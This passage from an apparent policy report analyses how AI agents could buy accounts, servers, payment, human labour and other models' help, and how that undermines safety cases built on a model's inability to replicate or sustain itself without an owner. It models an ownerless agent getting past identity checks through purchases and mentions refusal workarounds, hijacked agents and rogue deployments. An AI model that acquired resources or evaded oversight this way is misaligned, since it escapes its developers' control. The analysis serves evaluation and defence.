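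Resold accounts with the ordinary chatbot companies, some presumably stolen, have been traded more actively. Forum users wanted cheap premium access because they kept reaching their usage limits. In 2026 Hughes and colleagues also saw more sellers offering fake access to Claude, and growing demand for skills, the same kind of package lawful agents use.

Buyers mostly used AI for routine work, such as writing ordinary code, filling websites with text, running social media bots and producing messages for romance scams. Discussions of agents were mainly about dull administrative jobs. In the data up to the end of 2025, the researchers found no market for agents that would set up servers, manage botnets or cash out. They argue that guides and services would have appeared if many people were succeeding.

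That is good evidence about open forums but weaker evidence about skilled groups, which can work in private and have no reason to advertise. Anthropic, reporting on its own models, has described cyber-espionage groups that used coding assistants to run common open-source tools on a larger scale. Hughes and colleagues also cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate. Their data end in July 2026, the month Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a government test. Newer models have come out since, so the absence of a market up to then is a poor guide to what criminals will do with agents in 2027.

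Refusals appear to have made crime harder. Forum users complained that workarounds usually stopped working within days, and that the open models they turned to were slower and less capable. But a refusal by one model matters less when others are available. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe by itself. It concluded that developers should judge a release alongside the other models available and keep testing as new ones appear.

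### What a specialist can still sell

The best evidence that agents gain from hiring specialists also comes from the *Diagon* market. When agents could hire each other, each completed task produced 1.58 times as much value, after computing costs, as when they did all their own work. But the simulation's design favoured trade. Liu and colleagues used small models, gave each agent a skill that others couldn't copy, and set the reward for each task to at least five times a standard model's computing cost. Outside the simulation, an agent can often download a skill instead of hiring a specialist, and a stronger model may not need the skill.

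Hiring also has transaction costs, even between machines, because agents use computing power to write bids, compare them and check the results. In *Diagon*, these costs made contracts for single tasks unworkable, so each contract covered ten tasks.

Suppose a general agent can do a job for $2 of computing. A specialist charges $1.20, and choosing it and checking its work costs another $1. Hiring the specialist for one job therefore costs $2.20, so the general agent should do the job itself. If the same $1 covers ten jobs, hiring the specialist for all ten costs $13 instead of $20. But if a new general model can do each job for $1.25, ten jobs cost $12.50 without the specialist, and it loses the customer even though its service is no worse.

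Specialist agents whose only advantage is skill will therefore probably keep losing customers to general models, and will have to keep improving or cutting prices. They may last longest in large, repetitive jobs, where a small model can be much cheaper to run. Suppliers with private data, licensed software or an accountable owner are more likely to keep their customers. Many of the agents sold as specialists on marketplaces may turn out to be ordinary models with access to useful data or software.

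A model can become more capable without becoming more willing to do what it is asked. Willingness alone is already cheap, since anyone can run an open model that rarely refuses. Willingness combined with skill that open models don't yet have could command a high price. That premium should shrink whenever a strong new open model comes out, and grow if the best closed models pull further ahead.

Marketplaces like OKX's could test part of this forecast by publishing specialists' prices alongside the cost of using a current general model for the same job. If unrelated customers keep paying more for the specialist after several new generations of general models, the specialist has something those models lack.

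## Safety thresholds that test the model alone

Leading AI developers' safety policies rely partly on tests of what a model can do alone. How much purchased services weaken those policies depends on which abilities the policies cover and whether anyone sells the abilities the model lacks.

### How a threshold policy works

A developer starts with a threat model, which describes how an AI model could contribute to a severe harm. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that harm becomes meaningfully more likely. Evaluations estimate whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

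OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this method to cybersecurity, among other areas. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it removes bottlenecks that limit how many attacks criminals can carry out, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance. If the model scores below them, an internal advisory group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too.

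When a model is below the threshold, its developer argues that it is safe to release because it can't do the harmful task (the inability argument). In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that, in the areas it tracked, its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. OpenAI also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims that could show that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer didn't intend, won't cause severe harm.

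Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) allows the same argument. When serious sabotage by an AI system first becomes plausible, Anthropic expects that the case for safety may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add evidence from monitoring, restrictions and the model's behaviour.

Purchased services threaten some such claims more than others. A developer may also argue that a model can't cause harm because its restricted permissions prevent it from acting on the outside world. That argument holds as long as the restrictions also keep the agent away from sellers. An argument that the agent would fail an identity check, however, depends on what other people are willing to sell, which the developer doesn't control.

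### Better models have already weakened the argument

When it introduced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

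The same problem arose with automated AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for this capability, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like.

A developer may also have reasons to avoid finding that a model has crossed a threshold. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that such a finding could lead to very expensive protections or even a pause in development under the earlier policy. Version 3.0 dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned some stronger future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It also began publishing regular Risk Reports assessing the overall danger. Williams and Freund think the change is more honest than leaving in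 place a promise the company might not keep, though they note that the new system still relies largely on self-reporting.

OpenAI could no longer rely on the inability argument in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. Two days later, the company released it as GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

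In these cases the models had become more capable without any new service. Purchased services should help more where a model still fails because it lacks access or standing, as it might when trying to keep itself running without an owner.

### Few thresholds cover replication

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. In October 2024 the company replaced it with a "checkpoint", which led to more testing and faster preparation but did not automatically require stricter safeguards. It had concluded that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, didn't justify its next level of protection. Version 3.4 of the policy has four thresholds, none of them for replication: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research.

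OpenAI made a similar change in 2025, when it split up a group of risks it had called "model autonomy". It kept thresholds for self-improvement, but moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to a list of research categories, which have no thresholds of their own. OpenAI said its threat models for these two risks weren't yet mature enough.

The AI commentator thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that autonomy was developing too quickly for this. He cited RepliBench, a benchmark for autonomous replication released the same week, as evidence that models were already close. METR's 2026 finding about rogue deployments inside leading AI companies gives his concern some support.

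OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European law, comes closer to a replication threshold. The highest of its three tiers for loss of control includes, as an example, a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity despite active countermeasures. But OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. It also describes a model in the top tier as better than the most expert humans at most complex projects. An agent that can pay for accounts and servers might acquire resources well before it is that capable.

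OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites Astra's test results and an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence of the growing risks.

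According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's version 3.0, from September 2025, has thresholds for cyber attacks, biological and similar weapons, and automated AI research. The paper compares the three companies' thresholds only in those areas, so the comparison doesn't show whether Google DeepMind has one for replication.

When a policy has no threshold for a risk, a model can pose that risk without triggering any safeguards. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview, the more capable model, triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold, although Anthropic could still protect it for other reasons. A model that became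 able to replicate could likewise trigger nothing under a policy with no threshold for replication.

### What happens when weak steps are for sale

Suppose an agent with no owner has to support itself for a month. It must complete five steps, and the table gives an invented probability of success for each.

| Step | Agent alone | Agent that buys the last two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find customers | 0.9 | 0.9 |
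| Do the work | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Keep its own software running | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Get an account that can receive payment | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Keep a server for the month | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| All five steps | 0.36% | 47% |

If every step is necessary, the chance of success is the product of the five probabilities. Without the two purchases, the agent succeeds about once in 274 attempts. The account makes success 16 times as likely and the server makes it eight times as likely, so with both, the same model succeeds 128 times as often, or nearly half the time.

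Evaluators could easily miss this. If they tested the agent alone ten times, they would have a 96% chance of seeing no successes. With 100 attempts, the chance would still be 69%.

Each service also helps more when the agent has the other. Buying only the account raises the chance of success to 5.8%, and buying only the server raises it to 2.9%. The server adds about 2.6 percentage points for an agent without a purchased account, but 41 points for an agent that has one. The last missing service to come on the market can therefore raise the chance of success much more than the ones before it.

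Buying pays when the extra chance of success, multiplied by the value of a success, exceeds the price. If the account and server together cost $40 per attempt, a success has to be worth at least:

$40 ÷ (0.4666 − 0.0036) ≈ $86

If an agent can wait to buy until the first three steps have succeeded, only 73% of attempts require a purchase, so the break-even value falls to about $63.

Some inability arguments still hold when the agent can buy help. Suppose the task has a sixth step that the agent completes one time in 100, and nobody sells help with it. The two purchases make success 128 times as likely, but the chance of success only rises from 0.004% to 0.47%. A developer can still rely on the agent's weakness at that step, as long as it keeps checking that nobody has started selling help with it.

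### How far to trust the 128

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. Anterola and colleagues point out that the product is exact even without this assumption if each probability is conditional on success at all the earlier steps. But evaluators often test steps separately, and a purchase at one step can change the chances at the next.

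The next table shows three changes to the invented example. First, finding and managing the sellers might be a separate step, which the agent gets right half the time. Second, a server company might distrust payments from a purchased account, so the server lasts the month only 30% of the time. Third, an agent skilled enough to get an account alone might also be unusually good at keeping a server, keeping one 50% of the time.

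| Assumption | Agent alone | With purchases | Times as likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 0.36% | 47% | 128 |
| Managing sellers works half the time | 0.36% | 23% | 64 |
| Purchased account makes the server less reliable | 0.36% | 17% | 48 |
| Agents that get an account alone are better at keeping a server | 1.8% | 47% | 26 |
| All three changes | 1.8% | 8.7% | 5 |

The figure of 128 is therefore fragile, and a realistic one could be much lower. Even a fivefold increase would be large for a safety case that assumed the agent's abilities were fixed.

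Other changes would help the agent. If it can try several sellers, the step fails only when all of them fail. Anterola and colleagues use this formula for steps with alternative routes:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − first route) × (1 − second route) × …

If an agent can try three sellers who each deliver half the time, and their failures are independent, it has an 88% chance of getting what it needs. Commoditisation can therefore make a step reliable even when no single seller is. But if all three sellers depend on the same bank, closing their accounts there could stop them all.

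### Do evaluators already allow for this?

Evaluators rarely test a model on its own. OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and gives it the best software tools available. Its Critical cyber threshold applies to a "tool-augmented" model, and some of its evaluations cover ordering materials online. In 2023, METR's testers gave GPT-4 a debit card and a false name. OpenAI also treats the result of any single test as a lower bound on what a model may do in use.

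These practices work well when an agent lacks software, since testers can connect a better browser in an afternoon. They work less well when it lacks standing, such as an account with years of history or a person willing to sign a lease, because these are harder to include in a test. If testers do include them, the result depends on which ones they chose. For example, testers who give the agent a working payment account are assuming that somebody would provide one outside the test.

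The 2025 definition of OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold requires the model to work "without human intervention". Read literally, this could exclude an agent that pays a person to complete one step, even though nobody is directing the agent. When OpenAI classified Astra, it used the phrase "without a person guiding each step", which is a much better fit for an agent that hires people.

### Which thresholds the services affect

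Thresholds for misuse mostly concern a human user, who already has a body, a legal name and probably a bank account. For novel weapons, Anthropic considers a well-resourced team that might have millions of dollars. Such a team doesn't need an agent to rent a server for it. The threshold depends on whether the model can replace expertise that only a few leading specialists have and that is difficult to buy. Service markets for agents should therefore change these assessments very little.

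Thresholds for autonomy are more exposed to service markets, because they are based on what a model could do with no person behind it. A better plan helps an ownerless agent much more if somebody will receive money on its behalf than if it has no way to receive money.

Agents could add new danger even though people can buy most of the same services. If a human fraudster can already hire a cash-out crew, an agent that hires the same crew doesn't make that fraud any worse. But an agent gains more from buying access to a bank account than a person who can open one. Agents can also make many more attempts than the people who now have the time and skill, so total harm could grow even if each attempt is no more dangerous.

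Purchases leave traces, such as payment records, messages and accounts that somebody can close. If each of the two purchases in the invented example had a 10% chance of getting the agent stopped, the agent's chance of success would fall from 47% to 38%. To bring it back to 0.36%, defenders would have to catch about 91% of purchases in time. Traces alone are therefore unlikely to restore the original inability argument, though they can help investigators afterwards.

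The company that runs the model may be best able to detect a purchase, because it can see the agent look for a seller and place the order. It can then suspend the account before the agent uses what it bought. This doesn't work for an agent running on its own copy of a model's weights, so the case for relying on traces is much weaker for models that anyone can download.

### Giving the agent a budget

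One remedy is to give the agent money during the test, let it buy what it lacks, and report its success rate at several budgets. The agent in the example would succeed 0.36% of the time with nothing to spend and 47% of the time with $40. A developer could set its threshold for a stated budget, such as the amount a small criminal group might invest.

Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that performance on the simulated network attack rose by up to 59% when models could use 100 million tokens, the pieces of text they process, instead of 10 million. The researchers who ran those tests saw no sign of the improvement levelling off. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a threshold without a fixed computing budget is too permissive, because a model that never succeeds at one budget may succeed at a larger one. For the same reason, a threshold should also fix how much money the model can spend.

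Evaluators can't responsibly send an agent to buy from criminals. The UK AI Security Institute's test, in which an agent attacked a real software project, also shows the risks of testing on the live internet. Simulated sellers would be safer, and they could charge prices that researchers have observed and fail or cheat as often as real sellers do. But agents may behave differently if they recognise the simulation, and somebody has to keep the prices up to date.

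A cheaper test avoids the market. Evaluators give the agent a working account and server, then measure how often it completes the rest of the task, which is 73% of the time in the example. Separate research on sellers would show that both purchases work 64% of the time, and multiplying the two figures gives the same 47%. This leaves out the agent's skill at finding and managing sellers, so the result is probably too high, though in a safety test it is better to overestimate the agent's ability than to underestimate it.

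This approach also needs far fewer attempts, because evaluators don't have to wait for an event that happens once in 274 tries. But a very small number of attempts still gives an imprecise estimate. Anterola and colleagues calculate that two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. They recommend fixing the number of attempts in advance and reporting the whole range.

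### Testing again when a service opens

Current policies mostly respond to changes in the model, not in the services it can buy. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It adds an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or finds that one it uses internally poses significantly greater risks. A new service meets neither condition, so Anthropic might not cover it until the next regular report, up to six months later.

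OpenAI tests again after a significant change in how it deploys a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. It also watches for new ways to get more capability from models and reassesses its tests as needed. This process could cover a new service, but only if someone on the testing team sees a seller as a way to make a model more capable.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* offers a better starting point. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records its reasons, along with "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A developer could name in that record the services that would undermine its justification. For example, if an agent is safe partly because it can't get a payment account, the record might require a new assessment once strangers can buy a reliable account for less than $100.

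Black-market prices are already a warning sign for phone-verified accounts. They could also prompt such an assessment, as long as whoever tracks them records how often purchases succeed.

A developer that has measured each step separately doesn't need to repeat every test. It can replace the model's success rate on the weak step with the seller's and see whether the overall success rate changes enough to matter. If it does, the developer of a hosted model can add monitoring or withdraw some of the model's tools. A developer that has published the weights can't recall them, so before release it would have to consider which services are likely to appear during the years when people may be using the model.

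### Thresholds based on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose basing misuse thresholds on expected harm, which for each route to harm is:

number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They add up the harm from each route, subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, and adjust for how the developer releases the model. Publishing the weights exposes the world to more of the model's capability than offering the model only to vetted customers.

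Services can raise both the chance of success and the number of attempts in this formula. Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts a year at a harmful task with the success rates in the example, and each success does $10,000 of damage. Buying services raises the expected harm from about $36,000 a year to about $4.7 million. If the better odds lead people to launch 5,000 attempts instead, it rises to $23 million. A threshold based only on the chance of success would miss the increase from the extra attempts.

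Real numbers are hard to find. For cyber attacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview could add $67.9 billion. To bring that below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut harmful use to about 1.5% of the level expected with public access. The $1 billion benchmark comes from a California law on catastrophic AI risks, where it applies to a single incident, so it is only a rough guide for an annual total.

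The researchers relied on their own judgment for many of the inputs, including how attacks divide among routes and how well safeguards work. They also left out the ways AI helps defenders. About 73% of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where defensive AI may help most. Their firmest conclusion is that public access exceeds the benchmark across the full range of estimates for the cost of cybercrime. The exact dollar figure shouldn't trigger any action by itself.

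For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a number. Attacks are so rare that nobody can check the estimates against experience. Their analysis does show why a single weak step reassures only temporarily. Physical work currently limits what a model's advice can achieve, but laboratory automation may remove some of that limit. They recommend treating the barrier as "a monitored, time-limited assumption rather than a standing fact". The same advice applies to identity checks and other barriers that agents may be able to pay someone to get past.

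The proposal doesn't yet cover agents acting without an owner. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues base the threshold on the pace of progress instead of expected harm, and set it at five times the normal rate for at least three months. They have no threshold for replication or long-range autonomy. Like biological weapons, those risks lack past cases to base an estimate on, so using the formula to set a dollar threshold for them would be mostly guesswork for now.

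A developer can still use the structure without the dollar figures. For each claim that a model couldn't operate on its own, the developer could list the necessary steps, identify which ones make failure likely, and record who sells help with those steps and at what price. An outside auditor could check this list much more easily than an estimate of worldwide harm.

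## What the cases share, and which services to expect

A developer can check whether anyone already sells help with the steps an agent does badly, but planning ahead means guessing what people will sell next. Six kinds of service supply most of what agents lack. The table rates each on the features that decide whether people make an input themselves or buy it, and on how easily better models or outside pressure could shrink its market. The ratings are rough judgments based on each market's history.

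| Service | Gap | Asset specificity | Frequency of need | Trust required | Lawful demand | How fast better models close the gap | Cutting off supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAPTCHA solving | Skill | Very low | Constant | Very little | Small | Fast | Hard |
| Hosting and chips | Access | Low for a server, higher for a cluster | Constant | Some | Very large | Slowly, as small models improve | Hard for servers, easier for chips |
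| Accounts and identity | Access and standing | Low for a mailbox, high for a legal identity | Often for accounts, rarely for identity | Little for a mailbox, a lot for an identity | Large | Fast for simple sign-ups, not at all for identity | Hard for new accounts, easier for verified ones |
| Payment and cash-out | Access and standing | Low for a wallet, higher for cash-out | Constant for payment, occasional for cash-out | Little for a wallet, a lot for cash-out | Very large for payment, almost none for cash-out | Hardly at all | Easiest at banks and stablecoin issuers |
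| Human labour | Access and standing | Low for an errand, high for a lasting signature | Occasional | Some for an errand, a lot for a signature | Moderate | Slowly, through robots | Hard |
| Other AI systems | Skill, or willingness to comply | Low to moderate | Often | Some | Large | Fast for skill | Easy for hosted models, nearly impossible for open ones |

Four of the six services have a standard part and a part that is hard to supply. Strangers can sell an agent a mailbox, a wallet, a small server or an errand, and the agent can easily switch sellers. A legal identity, a cash-out account or a signature on a lease needs a real person the buyer can trust for months, and a large cluster needs scarce chips. The standard parts should therefore grow much faster.

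### How far cybercrime is a guide

The history of cybercrime is most useful for predicting which inputs agents will need and how buyers will choose sellers. A spammer and an honest T-shirt shop needed much the same accounts, hosting and payment services. Criminals bought standard goods from strangers and went to people they knew for anything that required trust. AI agents in a simulated market did the same after sellers and buyers treated them badly.

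The history of cybercrime is less useful for predicting how large the markets will get, because most companies selling to agents are lawful. PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet* (2026) covers businesses adapting search engines, browsers and phone lines for AI agents. By comparison, sales of all cybercrime components other than cash-out on eight anonymous markets totaled about $610,000 over six years. The first figure is investment and the second is revenue, and many of the startups may fail, but no criminal supplier could raise money on that scale. Lawful companies also have addresses, bank accounts and investors, so regulators can reach them much more easily than they could reach a bulletproof host.

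Agents also differ from criminals as customers. A criminal who cheats a supplier risks a reputation that took years to build, and one who gets caught may go to prison, whereas an agent with no owner can start again under a new name. Sellers will probably ask such an agent to pay in advance, and the agent can't sue if nothing arrives, so both sides have reason to stick to cheap goods with instant delivery. Most of this difference disappears when an agent has an owner who can sign contracts and be sued.

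Agents can also learn skills that criminal crews had to hire people for. A crew that trained a good programmer gained only one, but once a developer trains a model to program, every copy of the model has the skill.

Criminals may also have a new way to get access and standing without buying either. In *AI, trusted access, criminal services are changing the outlook for defenders*, Manky (2026), who leads threat intelligence at the security company Fortinet, warns that companies are giving agents authority to update records and start transactions, and that an attacker who hijacks an agent can use its permissions. If hijacking proves easy, criminals will need fewer false identities, and the market for those identities could grow more slowly than the need for standing would suggest.

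### Will agents do the specialists' work themselves?

The main rival forecast is that agents will take over the specialists' work and service markets will shrink. In the boldest version, Ryan Flores of the security company Trend Micro (2025) predicted that people would remember 2026 as the year cybercrime "stopped being a service industry" and became fully automated.

Hilt and McArdle, also at Trend Micro, explain how this might happen. Criminals now choose services from different sellers and combine them by hand. In the future, one program could plan an attack, assign tasks to specialised agents and change tactics when a defence blocks one of them. SecurityBrief US adds that ransomware groups would then need fewer skilled affiliates, the outside crews that carry out intrusions and extortion. Hilt and McArdle also built a test system that sorts stolen records and drafts extortion e-mails,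 replacing weeks of manual work.

The economic argument applies only to inputs that an agent can make. For those inputs it is sound, because the criminal avoids the transaction costs of buying them.

Trend Micro's prediction for 2026 has failed, at least for ransomware. In a November talk in Dublin, reported in *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years* (Coker, 2026), McArdle said that ransomware groups were using AI to work faster and to find the most valuable files, but that the overall process, from access brokers to the threat to publish stolen data, had not changed. Some groups did use chatbots for the first stage of negotiation with victims. This is a small piece of evidence for absorption, because van Wegberg and colleagues suspected that a lack of customer support was holding newcomers back.

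McArdle now expects the big changes in 2027. He thinks AI will make initial access less valuable, and that brokers will respond by selling privilege escalation, which means gaining wider powers inside a network someone has already entered. But privilege escalation is also mostly a skill, so agents may soon take over that work.

By contrast, Fortinet's Manky expects criminals to package models, tools and support into services that others can buy, though he cautions that advertised capabilities don't always become reliable products. Hilt and McArdle themselves expect marketplaces for criminal agents in the medium term. Both forecasts come from companies that sell defences against cybercrime, which have a reason to make any change sound dramatic.

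The best independent evidence comes from Hughes and colleagues, who asked whether AI was transforming the criminal economy or just speeding it up. They found that it was intensifying the existing service trade. Even in their most extreme scenario, a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that would let one person automate much more of a criminal operation, they expect some human labour to remain and groups to compete for infected machines, servers and payment infrastructure.

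Their observations from 2026 fit the distinction between skill and access well. Forum users reported that prices for software services were falling and freelance work was drying up. Discussion of phone farms and residential proxies, however, increased notably. These are collections of real phones and home internet connections that make automated activity look like that of ordinary customers. The evidence consists of posts rather than sales, and some people discussing phone farms may have been building their own. But it suggests that criminals need less help with programming and still need things software can't produce.

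Absorption could still shrink criminals' total spending on services. Suppose an operation pays specialists $1,000, with $600 going to skills and $400 to access and standing. If an agent cuts the cost of the skills to $60, the operation spends $460, 87% of it on access and standing. Total spending on services then falls unless the number of operations rises to about 2.2 times its earlier level.

Expert forecasts of cybercrime losses fall on both sides of that figure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, the median expert forecast for 2028 was $35 billion if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid. Those amounts are about 1.7 and 2.4 times the experts' starting point, the nearly $21 billion in losses reported to the FBI for 2025. If the number of operations grew as much as losses, spending on services in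 the example would be about $770 with slow progress and $1,100 with rapid progress.

The example's prices are invented, and losses could grow because each crime takes more from its victims, so the total could easily rise or fall. Hughes and colleagues also describe markets where automation has cut the profit from each victim and newcomers find few victims left, which would limit the number of new operations. The change in what criminals buy is easier to predict, because cheaper skills raise the share of spending that goes to access and standing in every version of the example.

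### How reliable are forecasts from past cases?

In tests, forecasting from similar past cases has helped, but not enough to justify much confidence. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to list past cases similar to a current conflict, rate how similar they were and note how each had ended. Across eight conflicts, forecasts based on these lists were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts' unaided forecasts. Even among experts who could think of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one, accuracy was only 60%.

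*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) studied a four-year forecasting tournament on world events. Trained forecasters could report which principles they had used. When they cited comparison classes (groups of similar past events), their average error score was 0.17, against 0.49 for untrained forecasters. Part of that gap probably comes from the questions, since people are more likely to cite a comparison class when an obvious one exists. The training itself, which taught comparison classes along with other principles, reduced error by 6% to 12%.

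According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, successful forecasters in the same tournament started with how similar cases had turned out, then adjusted cautiously for the differences. World events seemed somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much less so at five. The end of 2028 is about two years away, so a forecast to that date is near the two-year limit. AI Impacts also warns that these results may not carry over from geopolitics to technology.

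The choice of past cases can determine the forecast. The essay *Multitudinous outside views* points out that forecasters have no clear way to judge which group of past events is the right one. Criminal components on anonymous markets mostly sold slowly, while successful software startups grow very fast. Lawful services for agents seem closer to the startups, and misuse seems closer to the criminal markets, so each needs its own forecast. Both groups probably make growth forecasts too optimistic, because researchers and journalists pay more attention to markets that became large.

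A later tournament, held in 2022, suggests that forecasts about technology can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level by the deadline. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

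These are only two fields, but they are a reason to expect models to improve faster than people predict, and businesses that depend on equipment and customers to grow more slowly than they predict. Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a method that simply extended the current trend.

Confidence does not guarantee accuracy either. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a study of conflict forecasts in which the 68 made with high confidence were right 28% of the time and the 35 made with low confidence were right 41%. The samples are too small to show that confidence makes forecasts worse, but the results give no reason to trust a forecast because its author is confident.

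### Forecast to the end of 2028

The forecast in the next two tables is original to this report. Given the research on forecasting accuracy, no probability is above 75%. The tables rank services by expected growth relative to their present size. The forecast events differ in difficulty, so a higher-ranked service can have a lower probability.

**Lawful services**

| Rank | Service | Event by the end of 2028 | Probability | What would lower it |
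| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Payment | A study that screens out self-dealing finds that agents spent at least $1 million in one month through x402 or similar systems | 60% | Screened spending is still below $50,000 a month at the end of 2027 |
| 2 | Accounts, e-mail and phone numbers | One company reports 5 million agents with their own mailbox or phone number | 75% | Large sites reject these addresses, or agents mostly use their owners' accounts |
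| 3 | Hosting | A cloud company reports $1 billion in annual revenue from products made for running agents | 75% | Customers keep running agents on ordinary servers |
| 4 | Other AI systems | A marketplace shows that agents paid $10 million in a year to specialist agents with unrelated owners | 35% | General models do the same jobs for less |
| 5 | Human labour | A hiring site reports 100,000 paid jobs in a year for software customers | 35% | Independent counts find that most customers are people |
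| 6 | CAPTCHA solving | A company reports $50 million in annual revenue from solving CAPTCHAs for agents | 5% | Ordinary models pass nearly every puzzle without extra help |

Payment comes first because agents' spending starts from a very low base. Hodge estimated that agents recently spent $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402, so reaching $1 million a month would require growth of about a hundredfold or more. Mastercard, Cloudflare and Coinbase have launched products that make it easier for agents to pay. But the probability is only 60%, because measured growth has been weak so far and large sellers can still refuse agents' money.

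The forecast for specialist agents depends heavily on what agents buy. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), an article in Chinese about Chainalysis's data, reports that the largest category of x402 purchases was model inference (paying for each use of an AI model), followed by data and search. Paying to run an ordinary model is more like buying a basic input than hiring a specialist, so these payments would not count towards the event in the table.

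Common standards could make it easier for an agent to find and instruct a specialist it wants to hire, though they would do little to help it judge the specialist's work. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reports that rival AI companies are working on shared protocols so that their agents can communicate.

**Misuse**

| Rank | Service | Event by the end of 2028 | Probability | What would lower it |
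| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Accounts and phone numbers | A court filing or incident report describes an agent that chose and paid a seller of accounts or numbers during a crime | 60% | Agents open their own accounts, or criminals hijack lawful agents |
| 2 | Hosting | Police or researchers document a reseller that rents advanced AI chips to anonymous customers and ignores abuse reports | 60% | Chip rental companies start to identify small customers |
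| 3 | Other AI systems | Seized records show that a service selling agents or stolen model access to criminals earned $1 million in a year | 45% | Free open models become good enough for most crimes |
| 4 | Human labour | Prosecutors bring charges over a crime in which an agent hired a worker who didn't know its purpose | 40% | Hiring sites identify customers and compare their jobs |
| 5 | Cash-out | Investigators document an agent that arranged its own cash-out, with no person directing it | 25% | Agents' independent income remains tiny |
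| 6 | CAPTCHA solving | A repeat of the 2023 study finds more requests per worker account at solving farms | 15% | Software replaces more of the workers |

Every event in this table requires somebody to discover the misuse and publish it, so misuse could grow faster than these events suggest, especially where agents trade privately. Other possibilities are much less likely. For example, there is about a 5% chance that anyone documents a host knowingly keeping a large cluster running for agents with no owner.

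Misuse of a lawful service doesn't have to grow as fast as the service itself. Suppose the number of agents' mailboxes rises from 500,000 to 5 million, while better screening cuts the share used for fraud from 1% to 0.3%. The service would be much safer for the average recipient, but the number of fraudulent mailboxes would triple from 5,000 to 15,000. Companies should therefore publish both the share and the number. Total losses from cybercrime can't show whether misuse is keeping pace with the service, because they were already rising before agents contributed much to them.

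If the probabilities are right on average, about five of the 12 events should happen. The events are linked, though. Fast adoption of agents would make many of them more likely at once, so three or eight would not be very surprising.

Anyone can score the forecast at the end of 2028. For each event, subtract the result (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't) from the probability, square the difference, and average the 12 squares. The expected score is about 0.20 if the probabilities are accurate. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so a score above that would mean the forecast was worse than having no information.

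### What has worked against each market

| Market | What worked best | What had little lasting effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAPTCHA solving | Checking a visitor's history and behaviour | Harder puzzles |
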